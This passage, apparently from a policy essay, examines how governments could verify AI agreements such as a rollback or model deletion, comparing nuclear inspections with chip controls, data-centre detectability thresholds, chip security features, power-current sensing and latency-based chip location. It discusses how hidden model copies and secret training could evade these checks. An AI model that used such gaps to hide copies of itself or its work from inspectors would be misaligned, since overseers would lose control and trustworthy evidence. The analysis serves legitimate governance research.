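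Inspectors could report that they had found no undeclared copy of the AI model, much as the IAEA did for uranium in 1992. But further years of searching would add little in the AI case, because a copy on a drive in a safe leaves no trace until somebody uses it, so governments should plan as if one might exist.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some researchers think nuclear verification is a poor guide to verifying AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate against objective standards, but that nothing similar can detect harmful results from an AI system before they happen. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that physical checks, such as weighing uranium, do not require an inspector as capable as the thing inspected. Checks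 on capabilities do, because a tester less capable than a model may not recognise everything it can do.

The usual proposal is to inspect the chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the debate, describes how researchers have proposed controlling chips because software is hard to verify, much as nuclear treaties control fissile material. Baker and colleagues give the practical reason that chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, while data and algorithms take up very little. This approach works well for limits on new training but poorly for a rollback, because counting chips shows what somebody could train next year, not what is on a drive today.

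But the objection also overstates how well nuclear verification works. Where measurement failed at the Y-Plant, the IAEA relied on logs and on engineers who could explain them. AI companies have both, but AI has no equivalent of uranium, a scarce material that nobody can copy.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that checks on monitored chips can't rule out work in secret data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably trace one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A given capability needs fewer chips every year, so the data centres that could undo a rollback would gradually become harder to detect. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and think verification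 should buy time to prepare defences. That aim is more modest than a rollback, and probably the right one for any capability that is already widespread.

### What anyone has tried

Most of these methods are still only proposals. Site inspections are the main exception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring of a data centre. It also cites an assessment that the strictest audits, designed to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear.

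Some chips already have security features that let outsiders run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute used them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect hackers could break the current versions. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought chip features able to withstand a competent government were still two to five years away.

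Sensors are at an earlier stage. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher recorded the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran them and did unrelated work. Some recordings include training hidden inside declared use of a finished model, the kind of cheating that compute accounting has to catch. But the study tested only one chip on a bench, and a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips.

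*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes locating chips by timing their replies to trusted servers. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of a server's request must be within 300 kilometres of that server. The paper classes the method as novel, meaning nobody yet uses it to verify export controls, and suggests such checks could serve as a trial for later AI agreements.

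Nobody seems to have rehearsed verifying that an AI model has been deleted. A company discarding a harmless old model could ask one employee to hide a copy, then invite inspectors to check the whole deletion process. If the inspectors failed to find the copy, governments would learn, at little risk, that a certificate of deletion is weak evidence that no copies remain.
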